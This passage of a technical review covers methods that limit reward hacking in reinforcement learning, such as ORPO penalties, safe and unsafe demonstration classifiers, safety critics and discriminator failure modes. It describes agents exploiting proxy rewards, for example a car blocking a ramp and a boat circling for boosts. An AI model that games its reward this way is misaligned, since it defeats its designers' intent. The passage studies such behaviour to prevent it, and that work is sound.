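Every figure in the simulator table comes from the coefficient λ that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues object that choosing it this way is infeasible in practice, because a designer who could measure the true reward during training would not need a proxy. The next table shows results for the χ² penalty on state-action pairs when λ is a fixed multiple of σ, the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the safe policy.

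| λ | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ | −1.85 | −12.20 | −113.3 | 7.99 |
| 0.5σ | −1.38 | −12.34 | −50.9 | 8.61 |
| 0.2σ | −1.15 | −12.18 | −47.5 | 9.17 |
| 0.1σ | −1.35 | −12.02 | −55.2 | 9.16 |
| 0.05σ | −54.35 | −11.65 | −93.3 | 9.04 |
| Safe policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

Using 0.2σ in every task would have given the best result in three tasks and roughly matched the safe policy in the pandemic task. This is encouraging, but finding it out required the true reward, and only a new task could test the rule. The margin for error is also narrow. In the traffic task, 0.1σ gives a good median but a standard deviation of 30, so at least one run went badly wrong, and at 0.05σ the median drops sharply. In the pandemic task, the best result is −11.17 at 0.02σ, and the next smaller setting gives −27.16.

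In theory, λ should be σ·√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the safe policy. A λ of 0.2σ corresponds to an r of 0.98, and 0.02σ to 0.9998. If the actual correlation is lower, the formula gives a heavier penalty than the one that worked best. This is because the formula is derived for the worst true reward consistent with r, and the actual one is usually less adverse. The most cautious choice, λ = σ, is heavy enough for any positive r. Policies trained with it clearly beat the safe policy in traffic and the tomato gridworld, and slightly in the pandemic task, but did worse in the glucose simulator.

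If the proxy is a model fitted to people's ratings, its prediction error gives a lower bound on r. Lemma A.8 states that if the mean squared error on the safe policy's behaviour is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, then r is at least 1 − ε. A slightly better bound is that 1 − r² is at most ε, because no linear prediction from the proxy can have a mean squared error below 1 − r² of that variance, and the proxy is itself such a prediction. The recommended λ is therefore at most σ·√ε. With an error of 4% of the variance, for example, a λ of 0.2σ would be enough. The ratings also have to cover the safe policy's rare behaviour, because omitting it can give a false r, as it does in a sample without ramp stops.

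Another option is to train with several coefficients and have people evaluate only the finished policies, starting with the heaviest penalty and lowering it while the results improve. This takes a handful of evaluations rather than a rating for every step. But the table shows two risks. In the pandemic task, the differences between neighbouring coefficients are often smaller than the differences between seeds, so the search could stop too early. In the traffic task, lowering the coefficient one setting too far produces a policy that blocks the ramp, and without a simulator, someone would have to test that policy in the real world.

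### Tasks where no coefficient works

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, ask whether a suitable λ exists. They compare three fixed policies: a safe one, one that was trained on the proxy reward and hacks it, and one trained on the true reward. A suitable λ must give the policy trained on the true reward a higher penalised score than the other two.

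Suppose, as an invented example, that the three policies have these proxy returns and distances from the safe policy:

| Policy | Proxy return | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on the true reward | 2 | 1 |
| Hacking | 5 | 2 |

The policy trained on the true reward scores 2 − λ, so it beats the safe policy only if λ is below 1. It beats the hacking policy, which scores 5 − 2λ, only if λ is above 3, so no coefficient does both. If the hacking policy were at a distance of 6, any λ between 0.6 and 1 would work. The penalty can therefore favour the better policy only when hacking takes the learner much further from the safe policy than training on the true reward does.

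Opryshko and colleagues calculated this for ten seeds in each of four gridworlds. They turned the learned action values into policies in two ways, either by making better actions more probable (softmax) or by taking the best action 95% of the time and a random action otherwise. The table shows the percentage of seeds for which some λ works.

| Gridworld | Softmax, √χ² | Softmax, KL | 5% random, √χ² | 5% random, KL |
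|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Absent Supervisor | 100 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Tomato Watering | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Rocks and Diamonds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No value of λ works in Rocks and Diamonds. The agent can flip a switch that makes the proxy reward give ten points for each rock, although the designer prefers diamonds.

The criticism is sound but narrower than the zeros suggest. Opryshko and colleagues scored finished policies and did not train any with ORPO. Their criterion also requires the policy trained on the true reward to rank first, whereas ORPO is useful if it finds a smaller improvement on the safe policy. The results also depend heavily on the safe policy. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version of the tomato task, the safe policy was a good one with some random actions mixed in, and the penalty worked very well. The pandemic result does fit the criticism, because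 a learner that stayed close to past lockdown strategies never came near the best achievable reward.

Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that needs no safe policy. Before adding a new experience to the training data, the algorithm simulates a short period of training with and without it. It then scores both policies with the reward model and value estimates learned so far, and rejects the experience if including it lowers the score. In seven tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward, though training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long in the continuous-control tasks. The method needs initial data free of hacking so that its estimates are sound at first, and it can't correct errors the estimates already contain. In a boat-racing game that rewards collecting boosts, for instance, the reward model learns that boosts are valuable, so the check accepts a policy that circles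 to collect them and never finishes the race.

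## Learning from both safe and unsafe examples

ORPO's penalty depends only on how far the learner is from the safe policy. In some of Opryshko and colleagues' gridworlds, no penalty coefficient worked because the useful policy was about as far from the safe policy as the harmful one was. Examples of harmful behaviour can help to separate the two. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDICE* that such examples often accumulate anyway, such as recordings from crashed vehicles or chatbot replies that users have reported.

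### Unfamiliar behaviour and known harm

A discriminator that separates the learner from the safe policy measures how unfamiliar the learner's behaviour is. Its optimal logits change as the learner changes, so the designer has to keep retraining it. A discriminator that separates data labelled safe from data labelled unsafe measures how closely the learner's behaviour resembles known harm. Neither of its datasets depends on the learner, so the designer can train it once and leave it fixed.

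An invented example with three places shows how the two differ. The unsafe drives are on the normal road half the time, because a drive that ends badly is mostly ordinary driving. The learner has started to use a new road that is in neither dataset.

| Place | Safe data | Unsafe data | Learner | Logit, learner against safe | Logit, unsafe against safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal road | 90% | 50% | 60% | −0.41 | −0.59 |
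| Cliff edge | 10% | 50% | 10% | 0 | 1.61 |
| New road | 0% | 0% | 30% | infinite | undefined |

The learner drives along the cliff edge as often as the safe policy does, so the first discriminator gives a logit of 0 there. The second gives 1.61, because the cliff edge is five times as common in the unsafe data as in the safe data. If the learner later spends 40% of its time at the cliff edge, the first logit rises to 1.39, but only after retraining, while the second stays at 1.61.

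On the new road, the first discriminator penalises the learner heavily even if the road is safe. The second has no data there and can only extrapolate. Suppose its only input is the distance to the nearest cliff, which is 20 metres on the normal road and 1 metre at the cliff edge, and it fits a straight line through the logits at those two points. On a new road 100 metres from any cliff, it outputs −9.8, so it classifies a road that nobody has driven as safe with far more confidence than the normal road. Training can steer the learner towards such errors, and a fixed classifier never corrects them.

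### How the two discriminators are related

Let p be the learner's occupancy of a state-action pair, g its share of the good data and b its share of the bad data. Suppose the designer pulls the learner towards the good data and pushes it away from the bad data with equal force:

½ · KL(learner, good) − ½ · KL(learner, bad)
= ½ · sum of p · [log(p/g) − log(p/b)]
= ½ · sum of p · log(b/g)

The learner's density appears in both logarithms and cancels, leaving half the average logit of the fixed classifier. For a learner that spends 60% of its time on the normal road and 40% at the cliff edge, the two KL divergences are 0.311 and 0.020. Half their difference is 0.146, which equals half the average logit.

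Minimising this objective therefore amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of −½ times the logit. Unlike a KL penalty towards the safe policy, this reward has no balance point where the learner's policy matches the safe one, and the learner does best by spending all its time wherever the logit is lowest. The cancellation also works only where there is data. On the new road both divergences are infinite, so their difference is undefined.

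Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, gave the bad data a smaller weight α than the good data. Rearranging their objective shows what the unequal weights leave behind:

KL(learner, good) − α · KL(learner, bad)
= (1 − α) · KL(learner, good) + α · sum of p · log(b/g)

This is a mixture of the two discriminators. It keeps a share 1 − α of the unfamiliarity penalty, so it still gives some protection on the new road. If the new road made up a tiny fraction of each dataset, the objective would grow without limit as that fraction shrank, whereas with equal weights the fraction would cancel.

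Suppose the learner can split its time between the normal road and the cliff edge however it likes, and has no task reward. The best split then depends on α:

| Weight α on the bad data | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time at the cliff edge | 10% | 6.0% | 1.2% | 0% |

When α is above 1, the leftover KL term changes sign and rewards the learner for moving away from the good data. Hoang and colleagues proved that the objective is convex when α is at most 1, but their algorithm, ContraDICE, requires α to be below 1.

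### Why unsafe examples alone are not enough

In the three-place example, unsafe data alone is not enough for a designer who has no safe policy. The unsafe drives spend half their time on the normal road and half at the cliff edge, so the data gives no reason to prefer one over the other. A learner that spends all its time in either place has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the unsafe data. If it goes to the new road, the divergence is infinite. An objective that rewards distance from the unsafe data therefore sends the learner to the new road, even though nothing is known about it.

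Jang and colleagues reject this objective for a related reason. KL has no upper bound, so maximising it is unstable even when the designer adds a second term that keeps the learner close to a larger dataset. *UNIQ* (2024) maximises the distance from an undesired policy, but it too does not rely on bad examples alone, since it uses an unlabelled dataset to approximate its objective.

In the first version of their paper, Laidlaw and colleagues tested how useful bad examples are when the learner also has a task reward. They trained a policy on the proxy reward until it hacked the reward, then trained a learner with a bonus for KL divergence from that policy. This only required flipping the sign of the discriminator's term in ORPO. The discriminator still needs retraining and still compares the learner with a reference policy, but the reference is now the reward-hacking policy. The table shows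 the median true reward over five seeds, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Away from hacking, state-action pairs | −1.07 ± 0.01 | −14.23 ± 5.02 | −93.2 ± 29.5 | 5.59 ± 0.32 |
| Away from hacking, states | −1.10 ± 0.04 | −14.28 ± 0.40 | −186.1 ± 18.0 | 5.32 ± 0.22 |
| Away from hacking, actions | −58.23 ± 2.95 | −8.35 ± 1.94 | −10.4 ± 0.2 | 1.98 ± 1.49 |
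| Hacking policy | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Safe policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |

Both occupancy versions improve greatly on the hacking policy in every task, but they beat the safe policy only in traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues' conclusion that they prevent reward hacking in all four tasks is therefore too generous. Traffic may be the easy case because it has one conspicuous exploit, the parked car. Once the learner avoids it, average speed is a reasonable guide again. A glucose controller can probably undertreat its patients in many ways, so it could avoid one and still use another.

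The action-based results are also mixed, as they are the worst in two tasks and the best in the pandemic task. The glucose figure of −10.4 is hard to believe, since training on the true reward reached only −43.4.

### Safe examples alone, with a safety reward

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, worked from the opposite kind of data. Their algorithm, SafeQIL, has safe demonstrations and an observable task reward but no unsafe examples. Although its discriminator supplies what they call a safety reward, it belongs to the first kind. It separates demonstrated states from states in the learner's stored experience, and it trains throughout. With φ as the probability that a state came from the demonstrations, the learner's reward is in effect

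φ · (task reward) + (1 − φ) · log φ

In unfamiliar states, the first term shrinks towards zero and the second dominates. Unlike the −log D reward used in imitation learning, log φ has no lower limit. At a density ratio of 20, φ is 0.048 and the second term is −2.90. Even when a learner matches the demonstrations perfectly, φ is one half everywhere, so the learner gets only half the task reward and loses a further 0.35 per step.

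As a further safeguard, SafeQIL caps the estimated value of an action in an unfamiliar state at the value of a demonstrated state. This limits how much a large task reward in the unfamiliar state can influence the learner.

Papadopoulos and Vouros recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among hazards. Each cell in the table gives the average reward, then the average safety cost, over three seeds. SAC (soft actor-critic), the reinforcement learning algorithm that SafeQIL builds on, is trained here on the task reward alone.

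| Task | SafeQIL | Imitation with a GAIL discriminator | SAC | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal | 5.3 / 34 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Point robot, circle | 27.1 / 29 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car, button | −3.8 / 70 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Car, push | −0.6 / 57 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL incurs 30% to 92% less cost than SAC. However, the human demonstrators incurred no cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL in three of the four tasks. A learner that copied them well would have beaten SafeQIL on both cost and reward in those three tasks. The results also vary a lot between seeds. In the button task, the standard deviation of the cost is 73, more than the average.

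### Labelling the learner's own attempts

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2023), in *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad*, used both kinds of example and let the learner produce them. Their algorithm, SIM, labels each trajectory (one complete run) by its total reward and total cost:

- A trajectory is good if its reward reaches an upper threshold and its cost is within the limit.
- It is bad if its reward falls below a lower threshold or its cost exceeds the limit.

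A trajectory within the cost limit gets no label if its reward lies between the two thresholds. The upper threshold is normally the average reward of the starting policy. The lower threshold is one standard deviation below the average reward of the learner's latest batch.

Three propositions explain why this should help. They concern a simpler version that clones actions from good trajectories and makes those from bad trajectories less probable. In Proposition 1, the starting policy meets the cost limit on average, and the bad set contains every trajectory that exceeds the limit and earns no more than the average reward. The ideal result is a policy that never produces a bad trajectory and keeps the others in their old proportions. That policy also meets the limit, and its average reward rises by

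(sum over bad trajectories of probability × shortfall from the average) / (1 − total probability of bad trajectories)

In the paper's example, one of four trajectories is bad. It has a probability of 1/6 and a reward of 3, while the average reward is 3.5, so removing it raises the average by (1/6 × 0.5)/(5/6) = 0.1.

Proposition 2 covers learning from bad trajectories alone. Every policy that avoids them then counts as equally good, even one with a poor reward. The proof uses three trajectories with rewards of 2, 3 and 8, of which only the first is bad. The starting policy takes them 20%, 20% and 60% of the time and has an average reward of 5.8 (the paper prints 5.6). A policy that takes the second 80% of the time and the third 20% avoids the bad trajectory, but its average reward is only 4.

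Proposition 3 relaxes the assumptions in three ways:

- If the bad set contains trajectories with no more than average reward and more than average cost, neither average gets worse, whether or not the starting policy meets the limit.
- If the starting policy breaks the limit, marking every trajectory above the limit as bad leads to a policy that meets it. The reward may fall.
- If nobody can write down the cost, it is enough that someone can recognise which trajectories violate the limit.

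The third case matters most for a designer who recognises harm but cannot specify it. But Propositions 1 and 3 assume that some policy can remove the bad trajectories without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. No such policy exists when good and bad trajectories begin with the same actions and chance determines which occurs.

SIM itself doesn't use cloning. Hoang and colleagues considered a weighted difference of KL divergences with one discriminator for each, but found that version unstable. They train a single classifier to separate bad data from an equal mixture of good data and the learner's latest data, and then use PPO to move the learner away from the bad side. Because the mixture includes the learner, the classifier still needs retraining. (The paper's formulas print the log ratio upside down. Anyone who implemented them literally would reward resemblance to the bad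 data.)

A classifier of this kind could in principle reward the learner for any behaviour absent from the unsafe data. SIM partly protects against this by adding newly labelled trajectories to both the safe and unsafe sets in every round. If the learner tries unfamiliar behaviour and the run ends badly, that trajectory enters the unsafe set. However, this protection requires the learner to commit violations during training and someone to detect them.

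Hoang and colleagues tested SIM on six Safety-Gym tasks with six seeds each and a cost limit of 18. They trained the starting policy with a looser limit of 28 so that it would supply more high-reward trajectories and more unsafe ones. They report that SIM had the highest reward of the methods that stayed safe in all six tasks, but they give learning curves instead of a table, so the margins are hard to judge. In two tasks, SIM also did better than versions that used only good or only bad trajectories, which agrees with Proposition 2. In two tasks with a hidden cost function, where SIM had only labels showing which trajectories broke the limit, it still found safe policies with competitive rewards.

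SIM's performance depends on the starting policy. When SIM began from six random policies, one run never reached a high reward, apparently because the learner found too few good trajectories to learn from. Making the upper threshold depend on its recent results improved that run.

The labelling rule has a serious weakness against reward hacking because it relies on whatever reward the designer can measure. If that reward is average speed, a run in which a car parks on the ramp can pass the upper threshold, and SIM labels it good unless the cost function covers blocked ramps. Learning from labelled examples helps against reward hacking only if the labels contain information that the proxy reward lacks.

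### Mixed and mislabelled data

Labelling every step is often impractical. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran note in *SafeMIL* that the cost of each step is difficult to specify, while whole trajectories that show risky behaviour are often feasible to collect. A classifier can avoid marking the ordinary steps in these trajectories as unsafe if the safe data contains the same steps. In the three-place example, the normal road gets a negative logit even though it makes up half the unsafe data.

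Wrong labels push the logits towards zero. If 10% of the drives in the safe set are really unsafe, the cliff edge accounts for 14% of that set instead of 10%, and its logit falls from 1.61 to 1.27. The effect is strongest for the most dangerous behaviours, where accuracy matters most. Anything in the unsafe data appears in the safe set at least a tenth as often, so no logit can exceed log 10, or 2.30, however dangerous the behaviour is. Once a minor hazard and a catastrophe are both close to this ceiling, a larger penalty coefficient can't restore the difference between them.

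Unlabelled data has the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose a company has some drives known to be unsafe and a large pool of unlabelled drives, a quarter of which are unsafe. The pool spends 80% of its time on the normal road and 20% at the cliff edge. A classifier that treats the whole pool as safe gives the cliff edge a logit of only 0.92. Jang and colleagues make the same objection to preference-based methods, which rank the whole pool above the labelled bad examples and so learn to prefer the bad examples in the pool.

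Positive-unlabelled learning corrects for this. It was designed for problems where only one class has labels, and here the labelled class is the unsafe one. If α is now the unsafe fraction of the pool, one can subtract the unsafe part:

safe data = (pool − α · unsafe data) / (1 − α)

With the correct α of 0.25, this gives (0.20 − 0.25 × 0.50)/0.75 = 0.10 for the cliff edge, which is exactly right. But α is unknown, and the result is sensitive to it.

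| Assumed α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 (correct) | 0.35 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit for the cliff edge | 0.92 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.56 | infinite |

Discriminator-weighted behavioural cloning (DWBC) trains its discriminator this way and uses the output to decide how strongly to copy each recorded action. Jang and colleagues object that it needs a search over settings, and testing each one may require running a policy in the real world.

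Their own method, SafeDICE, avoids the search by setting α to the smallest ratio of pool to unsafe data at any state-action pair. In the example, the ratios are 1.6 for the normal road and 0.4 for the cliff edge, so α is 0.4. SafeDICE would then estimate that safe drivers never go near the cliff edge, though they spend 10% of their time there. Jang and colleagues prove that this error is small if some behaviour is common in unsafe data and very rare in safe data. If the safe policy does it at most ε times as often as the unsafe policy, the estimate misplaces at most ε/(1 + ε) of the safe policy's time. In the example, ε is 0.2, so the bound is 17%, compared with an actual error of 10%.

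The rule can only overestimate α if the ratios are exact, which errs on the side of caution, but a single pair can make α too low when the ratios are estimated. If one manoeuvre in the unsafe recordings happens to be missing from the pool, its ratio estimated by counting is 0. SafeDICE would then set α to 0 and imitate the whole pool, including the unsafe drives. The method also depends on the pool being a mixture of two policies, whereas *OSIL* (2026) assumes unlabelled trajectories whose costs vary.

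Once it has α, SafeDICE needs no further interaction with the environment. It derives a reward from a fixed classifier that distinguishes unsafe data from the pool, solves a convex problem to estimate how often the safe policy would visit each recorded state-action pair, and uses these estimates to weight the recorded actions when cloning them.

SafeDICE has done poorly in later comparisons. *DexDICE* (2026) reports that SafeDICE exceeded the cost limit on 20 of 38 tasks, and attributes this to bad examples that cover too little of the unsafe behaviour. FISOR, a method that receives the true rewards and costs, stayed within the limit on 34 of the same tasks but gave up some return. In Hoang and colleagues' ContraDICE experiments, SafeDICE averaged 19.5 over 18 datasets, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert, compared with 26.4 for plain cloning of the unlabelled pool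 and 94.1 for ContraDICE.

Both comparisons come from the developers of competing methods. The second measures return rather than safety, and its "bad" trajectories are only unskilled. ContraDICE also had one expert trajectory for each MuJoCo locomotion dataset, while SafeDICE is designed to work without any. Most of the pool in those datasets was bad, which makes 1 − α small and magnifies every error in the subtraction.

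Comparing ContraDICE with and without its bad data is more informative. Its average was 78.8 without the bad examples, so they added about 15 points even though the method already had a good example to learn from.

### Predicting failure before it happens

A car heading for a cliff at 25 metres per second needs about 45 metres to stop if it can brake at 7 metres per second squared. At 30 metres from the edge, it will go over whatever the driver does. But it is still on the normal road at that point, and a classifier that receives only the position gives it a logit of −0.59.

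A safety critic is a network that predicts later failure. It gives a value of 1 to an action that causes failure at once. Otherwise,

risk now = γ · (expected risk at the next step)

At ten steps per second, the braking car reaches the edge after about 15 steps. If γ is 0.99, the critic's value at 30 metres is 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86. Srinivasan and colleagues introduced safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning (SQRL) in 2020. SQRL trains such a critic on one task, then uses it on another to exclude actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold.

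A penalty from a classifier can also train the learner to brake early, because PPO counts the penalties that follow an action. But the learner must first reach the edge often enough to link the penalties to its earlier actions. A critic already trained on such failures can signal the danger the first time the learner approaches the edge.

A classifier trained on whole drives learns some warning signs, since fast approaches to the edge are more common in drives that end badly. However, it doesn't distinguish what comes before an accident from what comes after, so standing on the hard shoulder with a damaged car may be the most typical "unsafe" state. Its logit also isn't a measure of risk. A logit of 1.61 means that the cliff edge is five times as common in unsafe drives as in safe ones. If only 1% of drives are unsafe, a given moment at the cliff edge belongs to an unsafe drive less than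 5% of the time.

The critic's predictions depend on which policy acts afterwards, which is a weakness because a careless policy fails from states where a careful one would recover. Pham, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* by labelling actions according to whether recovery is still possible. Their algorithm, CERES, trains a second policy only to survive, starting it from states the learner has visited. If this recovery policy survives for a set number of steps, CERES labels the action that led to the starting state, and those before it, as positive. If it fails in all of a fixed number of attempts, CERES labels that action and those after it as negative.

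CERES uses these labels to block actions instead of penalising them. A network looks at the current state and outputs a few linear limits on the action, such as a maximum acceleration. It learns from two requirements:

- A positive action must satisfy every limit.
- A negative action must violate at least one.

When the learner proposes a forbidden action, the system replaces it with the nearest permitted one. The limits on actions are learned, so this filter lacks the guarantee of one based on a verified model. Pham and colleagues found that the limits can be quite inaccurate early in training, and enforced them with a probability equal to the share of labelled actions that the limits classified correctly.

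They first tested the network with ready-made labels in a simulated maze. A person steered an agent to its target 500 times, which gave 7,228 positive examples. The 15,994 negative examples came from sampling moves that led straight into a wall or hole, and from reversing the person's moves. The reversed moves are questionable examples of danger, since stepping back to the place one just left is usually harmless. Training on them taught the network to treat backtracking as forbidden, which speeds up this task but is not the same as safety. With the learned limits, reward was higher at both the start and the end of training.

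In the second test, CERES generated its own labels while the agent learned to avoid randomly placed obstacles. In two of the four variants, the agent had momentum and could not stop instantly, so a single step did not reveal whether a move was safe. Pham and colleagues compared CERES with PPO and report that it could learn even when only the constraint network, not the policy, received the obstacles' positions. They show only reward curves, so the number of collisions avoided is unknown. CERES also has to restart the environment from chosen states, which is easy in a simulator but mostly impossible on a road. Early in training, the unskilled recovery policy will fail from states that a better policy could escape, and CERES will label the actions that led to them as unsafe.

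## When the discriminator is wrong or can be fooled

A learner trained with a discriminator penalty gets the most reward where the proxy reward is high and the discriminator's logit is low. If the discriminator mistakenly gives a low logit somewhere, training steers the learner there, just as it does towards flaws in the proxy. Most of the evidence on this and related failures comes from imitation learning, where the discriminator supplies the whole reward and its faults are easy to see.

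### Frozen and retrained discriminators

Suppose trusted drivers creep along the ramp at walking pace 0.5% of the time. The learner starts as a copy of them, so the best logit for creeping is 0. If creeping frees the highway almost as well as parking does, the learner may start to creep 20% of the time. The best logit is then log 40, or 3.69, but a discriminator frozen before the change still outputs 0, so the learner creeps without penalty.

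Retraining on the learner's latest log closes this gap. It also corrects genuine errors, because a learner that favours a misjudged pair produces many new examples of it, all labelled "learner". The labelling is automatic because the designer knows which policy produced each log, whereas a discriminator trained on safe and unsafe examples needs somebody to judge each new kind of behaviour before it can enter the training data.

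*Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) compared GAIL with random expert distillation (RED), whose reward comes from a network trained once on the expert's data. In every task, the RED policies got stuck repeating mediocre actions until the time limit ended the episode. This happened partly because RED's reward is always positive, so a policy earns more just by surviving longer. The reward also hardly varied once a policy roughly resembled the expert, and RED's frozen network can't learn to tell the two apart more finely, as a retrained discriminator can.

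### What retraining costs

Retraining the discriminator changes the reward for the same action, so the network that predicts future rewards is always partly out of date. Blondé and colleagues tried two standard ways of rescaling rewards with running statistics. Neither helped, and in some tests they made performance much worse. Their explanation is that the statistics still contained rewards from old versions of the discriminator.

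*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) found that policies pretrained by behavioural cloning usually got worse at the start of training, because the discriminator and the value network were still random. If the learner starts as a copy of the safe policy, the designer should therefore probably train both networks before updating the learner.

It is also hard to know how long to train the discriminator in each round. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a single update per policy step leaves the discriminator undertrained, which makes the reward noisy and open to hacking. Its method updates the discriminator several times per policy step and clips the rewards. Liu and colleagues likewise found that longer discriminator training helped with ORPO.

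But more training can also hurt. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (Ovinnikov and Buhmann, 2023) varied the number of updates in a two-dimensional navigation task where the expert scored about −23,700. GAIL scored −26,700 with one update per round, −22,300 with two and −33,000 with ten. The discriminator had only ten expert trajectories to learn from, so it may have memorised them.

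Retraining can also make the learner's policy oscillate. In the three-pair traffic example, the safe policy stands on the ramp 1% of the time. The best logit for standing there is 3.00 when the learner does it 20% of the time, and −2.30 when it does it 0.1% of the time. With a KL penalty and λ = 1, standing on the ramp therefore brings a penalty of 3.00 in one round and a bonus of 2.30 once the learner has almost stopped doing it. If standing earns 1 more proxy reward per step than cruising, the gain and the penalty balance when the learner stands there about 2.7% of the time. Small policy updates approach this point, but large ones can jump back and forth across it, so PPO's limit on each update helps.

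An exploit that the safe policy never uses can also come back after the learner drops it, because neither policy's log then contains examples of it for the discriminator to train on. A replay buffer of the learner's past behaviour, like the stored comparisons that Ma and colleagues used for language models, prevents this. Orsini and colleagues got the best imitation with the largest possible buffers, but when the discriminator is used as a penalty, old data makes it understate new departures from the safe policy.

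### Conflicting aims and the second generator

Vuong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Generator Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single policy can't both fool a discriminator and maximise its return. They work on offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset without further interaction. A value network Q predicts the return of each action, but its predictions can be far too high for actions missing from the data. One remedy is to train the policy to maximise

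Q + log D

where D is the discriminator's probability that an action came from the dataset.

The conflict arises when the dataset mixes good and bad actions. To be indistinguishable from the data, the policy must reproduce the bad actions too, whereas to maximise its return it must drop them. Theorem 4.1 gives the resulting compromise for the original GAN objective. If q is an action's share of the data, the policy's share is

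p = q · w/(2 − w), with w = e^(Q − ν)

where ν is a constant that makes the shares add up to one. Suppose half the recorded actions are good and half bad, and the good ones have a Q that is higher by 1. The policy then takes good actions 85% of the time. It still makes the bad choice 15% of the time, and the discriminator can still tell it from the data.

Vuong and colleagues' method, DASCO, adds an auxiliary generator trained only to fool the discriminator. The discriminator separates the dataset from an equal mixture of the policy's actions and the auxiliary generator's. If the policy takes only good actions, the auxiliary generator can supply the bad ones so that the mixture still matches the data. For an exact match, the auxiliary generator must take each action with probability 2q − p, where q is the action's probability in the data and p is its probability under the policy. This can't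 be negative, so the policy can take an action at most twice as often as it appears in the data, and can't take actions that never appear there.

The objective doesn't enforce this cap. If it did, a learner could stand on the ramp at most 2% of the time, which would suit a designer worried about reward hacking. Near an exact match, a small mismatch barely changes the discriminator loss, while extra return counts in full. If good actions make up 20% of the data, the cap is 40%. But under DASCO's theoretical objective, a Q advantage of 0.31 is enough to make the policy take good actions every time, and exploits tend to offer large advantages.

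DASCO therefore has a second safeguard, which gives Q less weight in the policy's update when the discriminator rates an action as unlikely. On two maze datasets, DASCO scored 64.4 and 74.1 with this weighting and 0 without it.

The next table gives total scores for DASCO and two established methods, conservative Q-learning (CQL) and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which keep the policy close to the distribution of recorded actions. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Vuong and colleagues made the noisy and biased versions by disturbing the recorded actions more in some parts of the maze than in others.

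| Benchmark | Datasets | CQL | IQL | DASCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, noisy or biased | 4 | 234.4 | 172.3 | 294.7 |
| AntMaze, standard | 6 | 414.0 | 431.3 | 506.1 |
| Locomotion | 6 | 523.5 | 500.6 | 534.9 |

The advantage is large in the mazes, where the policy has to combine pieces of mediocre trajectories, and small in locomotion, where much of the data is already good. Removing the auxiliary generator lowered scores by 9 to 16 points on each of the four datasets tested. In the noisy and biased mazes, Vuong and colleagues selected the final policies for all three methods by their true performance, so a designer who doesn't know the true performance might do worse.

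The argument applies only partly to discriminator penalties. A penalty discourages departures from the safe policy without forbidding them, so the learner isn't expected to fool the discriminator completely. The conflict matters when the safe policy does many things the learner should stop doing. A learner that drops the worse half of the safe policy's behaviour has a KL of 0.69 and a √χ² of 1, even if it does nothing new.

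A second generator, like the auxiliary policy in DASCO, could remove that drawback, but DASCO's discriminator only compares actions at recorded states, so it doesn't measure which states the policy reaches. A version that compared occupancies would have to run the auxiliary policy in the environment as well as the main one.

### Overconfidence and gradient penalties

When a discriminator separates the two logs almost perfectly, the learner's reward can become extreme. The 2025 survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* describes discriminators that become overconfident early in training and give poor transitions scores near one, which causes reward spikes and unstable updates.

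The reward can also become uninformative. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) simulated a perfect discriminator by giving a reward of 1 for every frame of the expert's recordings and 0 for every frame of the agent's. On a simple block-lifting task, agents trained this way reached about half the reward of the best method. When two irrelevant blocks lay on the table, they never started to learn.

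A gradient penalty limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change. The discriminator minimises

classification loss + c · average of (size of the slope − k)²

The slope measures how fast the output changes as the state and action change, c is the weight of the term, and k is the slope's target size, often 1. A function whose slope never exceeds some limit is called Lipschitz. A gradient penalty enforces the limit only approximately and only around the points where training measures the slope, so Blondé and colleagues call the reward locally Lipschitz.

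In the braking example, suppose no trusted driver brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, and the logit is 0 at that point. Without a limit on the slope, the logit might be 10 both for braking at 4.1 and for braking at 8. If the slope is at most 1, the logits are at most 0.1 and 4, so the learner can use the difference to move back towards the safe policy. However, the limit means that the logit no longer gives an accurate density ratio, and a guarantee based on χ² no longer strictly applies.

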